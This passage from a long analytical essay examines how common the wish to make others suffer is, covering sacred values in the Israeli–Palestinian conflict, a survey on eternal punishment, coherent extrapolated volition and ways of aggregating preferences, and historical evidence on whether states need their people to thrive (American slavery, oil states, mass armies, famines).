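So revenge can add to public support for a war even when people know that the target is innocent of the original crime. But few Americans expected the war to make them worse off, and most would never have to fight in it. They resemble the players who paid a few pence to destroy a stranger's money more than a nation that ruins itself.

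### Values people refuse to trade

People may also accept ruin to protect something they think nobody should sell. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

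All of these people opposed the compromises in question, but some would not trade the thing at stake for peace however much their people gained. Ginges and colleagues call them moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 per cent would never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent would never trade away either Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. More than 80 per cent of the refugees took this view of the right of return.

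Each person then reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. There were two experiments with each group. This is one from each:

| Group | Basic compromise | Version with a material gain | Version with a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and admits no refugees | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return |
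| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in a Palestinian state | Palestinians also live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel also recognises the right of return as historically legitimate, but only symbolically |

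Adding a gain to a deal made people who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as would be expected if people weigh costs and benefits. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The pattern was the same for Israelis and Palestinians.

The symbolic concessions, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred but which brought no material benefit, made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, halved the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. The absolutists did not think these deals any more likely to work, so greater confidence in the outcome does not explain the drop in hostility.

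The result for the refugees is the most striking, because the material gain was an ordinary good life. Adding peace and prosperity to the offer made the absolutists among them angrier. They may still have wanted both, but they seem to have objected to getting them in exchange for something they thought nobody could trade away. In the same way, a grieving mother who badly needs money might be insulted by an offer of it to drop a murder charge.

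This makes most of them more like the man who gives up his heating for his daughter's fees than like the man with the grudge. A less generous reading of the symbolic concessions is that the absolutists liked to see the other side lose something too, and Ginges and colleagues did predict that losses on both sides would reduce hostility. But some of the concessions were an apology or an act of recognition, which should do little to satisfy a person who wanted the enemy to suffer.

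Leaders said similar things in interviews. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas told the researchers in 2006 that negotiation over the right of return could begin once Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognised a Jewish state. Others ruled out any deal. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then the leader of Islamic Jihad, saying in 2009 that he would never accept a state of Israel.

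The experiments covered groups likely to hold such values, so the shares do not apply to Israelis or Palestinians in general. The deals were also hypothetical, so participants could be angry at them without facing any consequences. Approval of the 7 October attack fell in Gaza, which suggests that heavy losses do change some people's minds.

### Mistrust, and leaders with reasons of their own

In a joint survey in the summer of 2024, about two-thirds of Jewish Israelis and six in ten Palestinians said the other side wanted to commit genocide against them. Someone who believes this will see continued fighting as self-defence. In a PSR poll in August 2026, 72 per cent of Palestinians opposed Hamas disarming before a full Israeli withdrawal, and the same share said disarming would lead to renewed war instead of a withdrawal.

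It is hard to say how much of this mistrust is mistaken. Each side can point to what the other has done and to polls in which many people on the other side want all the land. But each seems to overlook the large minority, and on some questions the majority, who would settle for less. In both populations, mistrust explains more of what the polls found than revenge does. Palestinians became more interested in negotiation when they stopped believing that Hamas was winning, and Israelis wanted the war to end when it threatened the hostages. Some people in each population surely wanted the other to suffer, and the American evidence suggests that they made war easier to start. But the polls don't show that most people in either population would have ruined themselves to make the other suffer.

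The people who made the decisions had other motives. A small circle in Hamas planned the attack in secret, and Palestinians had not had a national election since 2006. By January 2025 only a fifth of Gazans supported Hamas rule, according to Atran and Gomez, but other parties had even less support, and Hamas had the guns. When hundreds of people in Gaza demonstrated against Hamas in March 2025, the family of one young protester said Hamas fighters had tortured him to death.

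Netanyahu could lose an election, but he had reasons to delay one. He was on trial for corruption, and two far-right parties he needed for his majority threatened to leave if he ended the war. One left over the January 2025 truce and returned in March, when Israel resumed the bombing. In August, when nearly two-thirds of Israelis wanted a deal, his security cabinet instead approved a plan to capture Gaza City. Netanyahu says he was trying to defeat Hamas, and his supporters argue that Hamas refused any reasonable agreement. Both claims could be true, and keeping his majority could still have mattered to him.

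Anger at Hamas did not make Israelis trust Netanyahu. Only about a third were even somewhat satisfied with him after the attack, about the same as in the spring before it. Feinstein and Ben-David found that the angriest people were, if anything, less satisfied than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Majority of Israelis want war to end, Netanyahu to resign* (2025) reports that by October 2025 a majority wanted him to resign.

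However, the public was sometimes more warlike than its leaders. When Hamas accepted the plan to give up its weapons in 2026, most Palestinians still opposed disarming before Israel had left.

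## How many people want others to suffer, and whether reflection would change them

Polls about a war rarely show whether its supporters want the enemy to suffer, because most of them also want to be safe. Questions about punishment alone give better evidence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, reports a survey in six countries about punishing people with unbearable pain that never ends. Endless pain cannot reform the person who suffers it, so people who want it probably want the suffering itself, unless they think the threat would deter others.

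### The survey on eternal punishment

The researchers recruited 3,082 adults online and asked how far they agreed with three statements, on a seven-point scale. Agreement alone was not enough to count. A person also had to choose "forever", the last of eleven options, when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and to say separately that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. One per cent would be about 80 million people. These are the percentages who met all three conditions:

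| Statement, in brief | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should make one for evil people | 11–14 | 19–25 |
| The world should have a system that causes deserving people endless pain | 8–11 | 19–24 |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11 | 16–23 |

Many more people agreed with the first statement alone (18–20 per cent in the main American and British samples and 51–57 per cent in the other four countries). In Pakistan the share fell from 51 per cent to 25 per cent when the researchers also required "forever", and to 10.5 per cent when they added the 1 per cent condition. Some people may have wanted hell as a threat, with almost nobody in it, and others were probably not reading closely.

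Careless answers are a serious worry because only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents passed the researchers' checks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, did not say they had answered completely honestly, or gave an impossible age. They also asked what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and excluded people whose answers to that and to the question about endless pain added up to more than 110 per cent. In Pakistan only 13 per cent passed. Readers objected that when so many people answer carelessly, some who pass the checks will have been careless too.

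The researchers replied that someone clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the results hardly changed under looser or stricter rules. The arithmetic supports the first point. Random clicks would produce agreement three times in seven, "forever" one time in eleven and at least 1 per cent nearly every time, so only about 4 per cent of random clickers would meet all three conditions. Including them in the sample would therefore lower a figure of 11 or 25 per cent. People who always choose the most extreme answer are more of a problem, but the 110 per cent rule removes those who drag every slider to the far end. When the researchers kept only the 748 people who passed the strictest checks, the answers were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

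No filter can remove people who read the question quickly and took it as a chance to condemn evil. The samples are also small, averaging about 180 people per country, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points around a figure of 20 per cent. Pakistan's sample was probably far smaller. The samples also did not represent whole populations. About 39 per cent of the Americans from one recruitment site were atheists or agnostics, compared with 14 per cent from another. The gap between China and the United States could therefore reflect recruitment and translation as well as culture.

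Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing, unlike the players who paid to destroy a stranger's money. The researchers accept this but point out that a powerful AI could one day make acting on such a wish as easy as ticking a box. The wish for endless punishment seems fairly common, at least as something people will say, but the figure for any one country is less reliable.

### Ideological fanaticism

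People who wanted to create hell scored slightly higher on a sadism questionnaire, but the correlation was only 0.25, so a general taste for cruelty explains little of this desire. The desire correlated slightly more strongly with answers to several questions about ideological fanaticism, between 0.26 and 0.37. Ideological fanaticism here means a combination of complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence.

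Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want even those people to suffer terribly or forever. A fanatic may drop both limits by treating everyone who disagrees as wicked and beyond redemption. The researchers think fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800, including those of Nazi Germany and the Taiping Rebellion, which killed more than 20 million people in China.

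They estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, hold fanatical views today. They call this a rough figure, and it may be too high. Their main measure is support for ideological violence, but for American Christians they rely partly on how many want the Bible to have a great deal of influence on the law, which someone can want without wanting anybody to suffer.

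### What people would want if they knew more

These wishes would be less worrying if people gave them up after thinking them through. That is part of the hope behind coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. He begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but wouldn't get him what he wants.

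An AI following the proposal would work out what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster and better, so that they noticed solutions they now miss.
- They were more like the people they wish they were.
- They had developed further in one another's company, and not each alone in a padded cell.

The third condition matters most for cruelty. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to stop hating people one day. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants. This conclusion depends on Fred already disapproving of his hatred, much as the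 unwilling addict disapproves of his craving. A man who was proud of hating Steve would be closer to E, the patient who endorses her anorexia.

The AI would then act where people's improved wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, adds that the AI should leave people alone where they would still disagree, as they might about pizza toppings. It also warns against trying CEV with the first advanced AI, because CEV is hard to get right.

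According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his 2004 version of the idea obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. People still use the name for the general idea, but there is no agreed procedure for working out what a person would want on reflection, and different procedures could give different answers.

### Whether a dictator would stay cruel

Oliver Habryka (2026) argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that even the Russian president's wishes, extended in this way, would probably lead to a good future. On Habryka's account, a dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay them off, crush his rivals and fake elections, whatever he would personally like. If he no longer had to fight for power, most of his reasons for cruelty would disappear. He would probably still want friends, admiration and a prosperous country,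 none of which requires anyone to suffer. The argument rests on why human rulers do terrible things, and Habryka does not think that all minds come to share the same values as they grow wiser.

Habryka also thinks that reaching the top mainly takes competence, and that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. The hardest case for this view is a ruler who wants to torture his enemies for ever. Habryka answers that such a ruler might torture thousands of real enemies and leave the rest of the universe to flourish. A man who hates Bob would be satisfied with torturing the one Bob who exists, and only a very strange person would create trillions of copies of Bob to torture as well.

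This claim is about scale, so it could hold even if some cruelty survived reflection. Habryka mainly compares the result with an empty universe or one run by an AI with inhuman values, and that comparison would not comfort Bob. People who care most about suffering may prefer the empty universe. *CEV*, an earlier utilitarian critique, suggests that an AI that turned everything into paperclips might cause far less suffering than one that carried out humanity's improved wishes.

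Some commenters thought cruelty could survive on a larger scale. One argued that certain people enjoy terrorising others, not just being obeyed, and would want their victims to suffer for its own sake. A religious zealot might also still want hell after losing his faith, because he has come to see a world with hell in it as just. The same commenter imagined a selfish ruler who left most of the universe unused and kept a small court to bully, leaving about as much terror as happiness. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, whose descendants would eventually fill the unused space.

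Another commenter suggested that a sadist mainly wants the feeling of power, and would stop hurting people if doing so no longer felt good. If so, an AI could give the sadist that feeling without anyone being hurt. Habryka doubted this, because the same reasoning could reduce every wish to a wish for pleasure. A sadist who refused this offer would want the harm itself, like the man with the grudge against his neighbours.

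A reply on LessWrong, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), argues that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person gains new abilities. Suppose Hitler gained perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If he gained the knowledge first, he might learn that the Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and drop his antisemitism in embarrassment. If he gained the control first, he might fix his hatred in place so that nothing he learned later could change it.

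A commenter answered that Yudkowsky's proposal already covers this, since the AI would consider every possible order and treat the differences as uncertainty. That helps if the AI follows the proposal, but a dictator with an obedient AI could choose the order himself.

The post's guess is that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would want others to suffer even if they themselves were completely secure. Commenters' guesses were lower, and none of the guesses came from data. One commenter thought that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, but put the risk of ending up with such a ruler at about 10 per cent, because cruel people are more likely to seek power. Another thought that fewer than 5 per cent would want large-scale suffering after reflection, although more might want revenge on particular enemies.

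*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to expect fanatics to resist changing their minds for longer than most people. A believer who thinks nobody can improve on a holy book may not want to learn anything that would change his mind, and he may wish he were more devout, not more open-minded. Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists who were careful enough to build a safe superintelligent AI might also be humble enough to let it question their beliefs. The researchers reply that terrorists could steal one instead. The researchers also say that many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning, and that many can reform.

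Reflection should weaken a wish for punishment that rests on a false belief, but perhaps not one that rests on a sense of justice, like that of Bradley's Jeff, who wants to suffer. A person could also keep the feeling but refuse to act on it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* by imagining an appalling torture for Hitler, but says he would never want to carry it out. Yudkowsky's method would presumably ignore such a wish, as it ignores Fred's.

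### How a cruel minority could threaten everyone

Even a few people who stayed cruel could do great damage under some ways of combining people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed settling moral disagreements through an imaginary parliament whose members bargain with one another. In his original version, if the members couldn't agree, one picked at random would decide everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm others. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added to Arbital in 2023.

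Let an empty universe be worth 0 to an ordinary member, heaven 1 and hell −100. Suppose that 99 per cent of members would make a heaven for everyone, and that 1 per cent would make a hell for everyone but themselves. To an ordinary member, the random choice is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than an empty universe, so ordinary members should accept any deal worth more than −0.01 to them, even one in which the cruel minority uses the entire universe as it likes and only promises not to make a hell. The minority doesn't need to bluff, because it would make a hell if there were no deal.

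More generally, if a share *p* of members would make a hell *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the fallback is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*, which is negative when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*).

People in the survey mostly wanted something narrower, which was hell for those who deserve it. Just over half said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves endless pain, and a quarter said at least 7 per cent. Suppose a cruel ruler sent only that many people to hell and gave everyone else heaven, and that ordinary members could not tell in advance who would be condemned. The minority would then usually have to be much larger to have the same power:

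| Whom the cruel minority would send to hell | Value of its rule to an ordinary member | Size of minority that makes the fallback worth less than zero |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | −100 | Over about 1% |
| 7% of people | −6.07 | Over about 14% |
| 1% of people | −0.01 | Over about 99% |

Most of the threat would disappear if the fallback for failed talks were to leave the world as it is. Nobody could then bring about hell by refusing to agree, although a stubborn minority could still block improvements. Yudkowsky's original rule, under which strong opposition counts heavily against a wish, should also rule out hell, because nearly everyone would object. But a fanatic who couldn't bear the way other people live might object strongly to almost everything. Requiring a large majority for every decision would also let a minority block changes that most people want.

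A simple majority vote would defeat a cruel 1 per cent but would not protect a group that most people hated. Giving each person a veto over what others do to them would protect everyone alive, but not new people whom somebody created in order to hurt them.

Another suggestion is to divide the universe equally and let people trade, which the philosopher William MacAskill thought in 2018 might turn out well. Without a ban on private hells, this could be as bad as the random choice. If 1 per cent of people filled their shares with new victims, the total would again be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and the suffering would be certain instead of a risk.

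### Evidence on changing a wish for punishment

Researchers have tested how much ordinary learning changes a wish to punish, though nobody can yet observe what people would want with an AI's knowledge. In 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts about it, except for those who supported it purely as retribution. Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, gave people information about the death penalty to read and found that support for it fell, but less among those who believed strongly in retribution.

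Robert Bohm and colleagues went further and taught students about the death penalty for a whole term. Support for it fell during the course, but *More Than Ten Years After* (2004), Bohm and Vogel's follow-up of former students, found that their opinions had mostly returned to what they were before it. Both results support doubts that knowledge alone removes a wish for retribution, though wanting a murderer executed is very different from wanting him in pain for ever.

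Meeting the offender may reduce the desire for revenge more than learning facts does. Heather Strang's *Repair or Revenge* (2002) describes an experiment in Canberra that randomly assigned cases to court or to a meeting between offender and victim. Among victims of violence, 45 per cent in the court group said they would harm the offender if they had the chance, compared with 9 per cent in the meeting group. The groups were small. Offenders at the meetings often apologised, so victims may have stopped wanting revenge because they had got something else they wanted, without changing their view of what wrongdoers deserve.

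False beliefs that feed hatred can also weaken. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But weaker belief may not end a wish for revenge. Many Americans who saw no connection between Iraq and the September 11 attacks still expected an invasion to satisfy their wish for revenge. Discussion made the Slovak students less destructive, but only towards strangers they had no reason to hate.

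Researchers could test this more directly by returning to the survey respondents who consistently wanted hell to exist. One reader suggested having a chatbot interview them and gently argue the other side. Researchers could also ask whether these people approve of their own wish, and check months later whether any change had lasted. To test the worry about Hitler, they could give some people the facts first and ask others to commit to their values first, then see whether the two groups reached different views.

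A change of mind would still not prove that reflection had caused it, just as a patient's gratitude does not prove that forced treatment revealed what she really valued. A skilled chatbot might talk gentle people into wanting people to suffer in hell as easily as it talked others out of it. Researchers would have to test whether the chatbot could change minds in both directions, because a method that worked equally well in either would only be measuring persuasion.

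## Whether states and other organisations need their people to thrive

The dependence explanation is that organisations treat people well because they need them fit for work, so even a ruler with cruel wishes may hold back. Slavery is a demanding test of this explanation because owners needed their slaves' labour, had paid high prices for them and lost the money if they died. Zoellner gave slavery as a refutation in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* but offered no evidence about how slaves lived. Economic historians have a good deal of such evidence for the American South.

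### Slaves in the American South

Owners cared whether slaves could work. According to Econlib, a skilled blacksmith sold for 55 per cent more than a prime field hand, and a disabled or unreliable slave for up to 65 per cent less. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that owners' interest in slaves' work protected slaves to a surprising degree. According to Weiss's review essay, also titled *Time on the Cross*, they claimed that slave farms were 35 per cent more efficient than northern family farms, that slaves' material conditions compared well with those of free industrial workers, and that a typical field hand received about 90 per cent of the income he produced over his lifetime.

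Critics attacked nearly all of this. Fogel and Engerman had used one plantation's records to estimate an average of 0.7 whippings per hand a year. Herbert Gutman calculated from the same records that a slave was whipped there every four or five days, often enough to frighten everyone who saw it. The claim about efficiency held up better than the claim about living conditions, which lost support largely because of new evidence on how tall slaves were. In a 1995 survey that Weiss describes, only about a third of economic historians rejected the efficiency claim.

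Hungry, sick or overworked children grow more slowly, and they can catch up if conditions improve. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808 but let owners ship them along the coast, and captains had to record each slave's age, sex and height to prevent smuggling. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, collected these lists for 146,168 people and compared them with modern height charts. A figure of 3 in this table means that the average slave was taller than only 3 per cent of people of the same age and sex on the modern charts:

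| Age | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5–9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10–14 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| 23–49 | 16.9 | 24.7 |

Steckel (1985), in *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, found that three-year-old slave children were shorter than children in the slums of twentieth-century Lagos. Children that small usually become small adults, but slaves caught up remarkably in their teens. They had started work at about ten, which alone would have slowed their growth, so their food must have become much better. Steckel (1986), in *A Peculiar Population*, calls the workers "remarkably well fed".

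Steckel also calculated whether it would have paid to feed the children properly. He assumed that a better diet would halve child deaths and let children start work at eight. Even then, extra pork would have earned an owner about 1.2 per cent a year on the money spent, compared with about 10 per cent from buying another slave. An owner who thought only of profit would therefore have kept small children hungry and fed them once they could work. We don't know how many owners reasoned this way, and Steckel thinks they may have learned it by trial and error. But slaves grew faster a few years after slave prices rose relative to the price of pork, which suggests that owners adjusted food or work to what a healthy slave was worth.

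Babies did worst. The amount of cotton pregnant women picked fell only gradually until about a week before they gave birth, and it rose again quickly within a month afterwards. In Steckel's study, a baby who survived its first month had about an 8 per cent chance of dying before its first birthday on a plantation with 75 slaves, and about a 14 per cent chance on one with 200. Fogel later accepted much of this, writing that masters did not generally work field hands to death but did overwork pregnant women so badly that infant deaths reached extraordinary levels.

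Those figures came from eleven plantations whose owners kept good records. McDevitt-Irwin (2025), in *US Infant Mortality under Slavery and after Emancipation*, estimated infant mortality for the whole population. Baby boys are more likely to die than baby girls, so where many infants die, fewer boys than usual are left among children under five. McDevitt-Irwin measured this relationship in countries that recorded births and deaths, mostly in Europe, and applied it to the American census. About 300 per 1,000 Black infants died in their first year in the 1850s, while the rate for white infants was probably below 100. Steckel had made his own national estimate by inferring birth weights from children's heights and deaths from birth weights. McDevitt-Irwin dismisses this as guesswork, but the two estimates are similar.

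After emancipation the Black infant death rate fell by a third, to about 200. This counts against the dependence explanation, because powerful men no longer had a financial interest in keeping these babies alive. The mother and her family now more often decided how soon she went back to the fields, and they wanted the child to live for its own sake. Other things also changed in those years, and the method assumes that census-takers missed boys and girls equally often, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

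*One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) measures the economic gains from emancipation by including the costs of slavery to enslaved people, which owners ignored. In an invented example, an enslaved person costs the owner 100 dollars a year and produces 100 dollars' worth of cotton, but would freely accept such work only for 250. Once free, the same person takes a job that pays 70 dollars and produces 70. Output falls by 30 dollars, but total costs, including those to the worker, fall by 180, so the country is 150 dollars better off. Farm output in the South did fall by about a third between 1860 and 1880, according to Chicago Booth. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that emancipation was equivalent to a rise of between 4 and 35 per cent in the productivity of the whole American economy. The range is wide because nobody can say precisely what slavery cost enslaved people.

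Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, built a model of the 1860 economy in which free workers choose where to live and how hard to work, and owners make those choices for slaves. Owners put slaves in malarial districts that free workers avoided, and kept them far from the northern border, which made escape harder. Allen et al. estimate, from the accounts of army forts that hired both free workers and slaves, that owners kept 82 per cent of what a slave's work was worth. Fogel and Engerman's figure of 10 per cent is for a whole life, including childhood, when a slave was fed but earned nothing. To get a slave to agree freely to the same life, an owner would have had to pay about thirteen times as much. In this model, total output rises by 9 per cent after emancipation, because freed people can move north and into better jobs, whereas in Hornbeck and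 Logan's analysis it falls. Either way, owners made good profits from a system that was dreadful for the workers.

Owners protected slaves only at the ages when it was profitable, and only in the ways that affected their work. The treatment of adults gives the dependence explanation some support, because owners did feed the people whose strength they were using, and that is all "in working order" strictly requires. The American slave population also grew, while most slave populations elsewhere in the Americas shrank unless traders brought in more people. That might be because Americans could no longer import replacements after 1808, though the American population was already growing before then. But owners let children go hungry, even though children are future workers, because buying adults paid better.

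### Governments that live off oil

A government that lives on taxes loses money when its people are ill, out of work or gone abroad. Taxpayers can also demand something in return for paying. Oil weakens both pressures on the government, because companies pay it for the oil and the wells need only a few technicians, many of them foreigners. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil money also lets rulers keep taxes low, so that people have less reason to demand a say, and pay for favours and soldiers. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* adds that large oil revenues give leaders more reason to cling to office.

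Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, is the standard example. It began producing oil in the 1990s. By 2024 its income per head was $6,745, more than twice the African average, according to CountryXray's *Equatorial Guinea*. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* reports that 61 per cent of people were poor in 2025, about a third had no piped water and a quarter had no electricity. President Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979 and won the last election with 94.9 per cent of the vote.

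Equatorial Guinea's government spent heavily on roads, ports and public buildings in the oil years, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025). Health, education and social protection together get only about 2 per cent of national income, according to the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025). The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum 2025* (2025) reports that education got 0.9 per cent in 2022, against an average of 2.6 per cent among the country's partners in the regional monetary union. Households pay about two-thirds of the cost of their health care. P4H Network's *Equatorial Guinea* gives a life expectancy of 60.7 years, compared with 75 in other countries in the same income group, although some estimates for Equatorial Guinea are two or three years higher.

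Cabo Verde makes a useful comparison. It is another small African state, a group of islands in the Atlantic with no oil and an income per head of roughly $5,000. UNICEF (2019) gave its life expectancy as 73, the highest in sub-Saharan Africa along with Mauritius and Seychelles. These are the numbers of children per 1,000 who die before the age of five, from UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* and UNICEF's *Cabo Verde*:

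| Year | Equatorial Guinea | Cabo Verde |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 177 | 56 |
| 2000 | 155 | 36 |
| 2010 | 109 | 27 |
| 2024 | 68 | 11 |

Although Equatorial Guinea has a higher income than Cabo Verde, its children are now about six times as likely to die. Before the oil, they were already three times as likely to die. Francisco Macías Nguema, the dictator whom Obiang overthrew, had killed or driven out perhaps a third of the population by 1979. So oil cannot have caused the misrule, though it may have paid for it to continue. Child deaths fell by more than 60 per cent in the oil years, about as much as in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, where most governments had far less to spend. Cabo Verde is an imperfect comparison, because its governments relied for many years on foreign aid, which, like oil money, doesn't come from taxing citizens.

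This difficulty is general, because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most earlier research had compared different countries over fairly short periods, so researchers could easily mistake an old difference for an effect of oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. If oil props up dictators, countries should become less democratic, or democratise less, after they come to depend on it, but Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern.

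Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, split the same data by date. They agree that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one since about 1980. In the 1970s, many governments in poorer countries took control of their oil. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so the ruler of an oil-rich country might still have had to rely on taxes. Andersen and Ross think Haber and Menaldo missed the change because they assumed that oil had affected politics in the same way for 200 years.

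If Andersen and Ross are right, the date fits the dependence explanation well, because oil started to block democracy only when the money began to reach rulers directly. But much else also changed around 1980, and both sides measured democracy, so applying their findings to health or happiness requires a further inference.

Norway gets a large income from oil and remains one of the healthiest and most democratic countries in the world. The usual explanation is that when a company struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, Norway had already had universal suffrage for more than half a century, along with strong unions, a working tax office and courts that ministers obeyed. Parliament put the money into a fund, and its rules limit spending to roughly what the investments earn. Taxes on people and ordinary businesses still pay for most of the budget, so the government continues to need people in work.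 Voters kept things that way. They could have chosen to stop paying tax and run the fund down, but the parties they elected mostly chose to save.

The small Gulf monarchies are a more serious problem for the dependence explanation. In Qatar, only about one resident in eight is a citizen. Citizens pay no income tax, get free health care and often have comfortable government jobs, although the economy could run without most citizens' work. Migrants build the stadiums and drive the lorries, and many have lived in crowded camps and worked through dangerous heat. Migrants are easy to replace because others are always willing to come, which partly explains their treatment. It doesn't explain why the ruling family treats the citizens so well. Perhaps the family is buying their loyalty, but then it needs them not to rebel, and they could stay loyal without working at all.

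### When rulers needed soldiers, peace or votes

The best evidence for the dependence explanation comes from mass armies. When Britain went to war in South Africa in 1899, army doctors turned away so many sickly volunteers that the government set up a committee on "physical deterioration". The committee reported in 1904, and by 1907 Parliament had allowed local councils to feed hungry schoolchildren and required schools to arrange medical inspections. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in the 1950s that as wars came to involve more of the population, governments generally took an interest in the health of more people, first soldiers, then children who would become soldiers, and finally civilians whose morale mattered.

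Later studies support him in part. Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel and colleagues found in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019) that countries facing a military rival expanded primary schooling more than others did. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage showed in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised top tax rates most steeply during the two world wars, and mainly in countries that called up mass armies. People accepted the argument that the rich should pay more tax if the poor had to send their sons to fight.

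Welfare spending, though, kept growing after armies shrank, which suggests that armies were not the main reason for welfare states. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Public social spending in rich countries has since risen, from about 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to more than 20 per cent. Much of it goes to pensioners, who are too old to serve. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the most generous welfare states, although it did conscript its young men. States may have started some programmes because they needed soldiers, then kept them because voters refused to give them up.

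Rulers also need people not to revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. They argued that poor people can threaten revolution only occasionally, for instance in a slump. If the elite respond by promising higher wages or cheaper bread, people have little reason to believe them, because the elite can break the promise once the threat has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so granting it can end the threat when such promises can't.

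Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested this on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Farm workers had rioted across southern England in 1830 and 1831, and places close to the riots were more likely to elect members of parliament who favoured reform. Fear of revolt therefore helped reform. But people threaten revolt because they want better lives, so this kind of dependence works only if the values explanation is at least partly true.

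Famines show how a government's need for votes can protect people when its need for workers does not. The Indian economist Amartya Sen pointed out that no substantial famine had ever struck a working democracy with a free press. Famines rarely kill ministers, and their victims are usually poor and easy to ignore. Where there are elections and a free press, ministers who ignore them risk losing office. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed two to three million people. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite several bad droughts. China, which had no elections or free press, had a famine from 1959 to 1961 that killed perhaps 30 million people. For much of that time, its leaders believed, or pretended to believe, reports of record harvests.

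The Bengal famine also shows authorities protecting the people they needed. They made sure that factory workers and officials in Calcutta, whom the war effort depended on, could get subsidised food, while labourers in the villages starved. Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food as in other recent years, but that rural labourers could no longer afford it.

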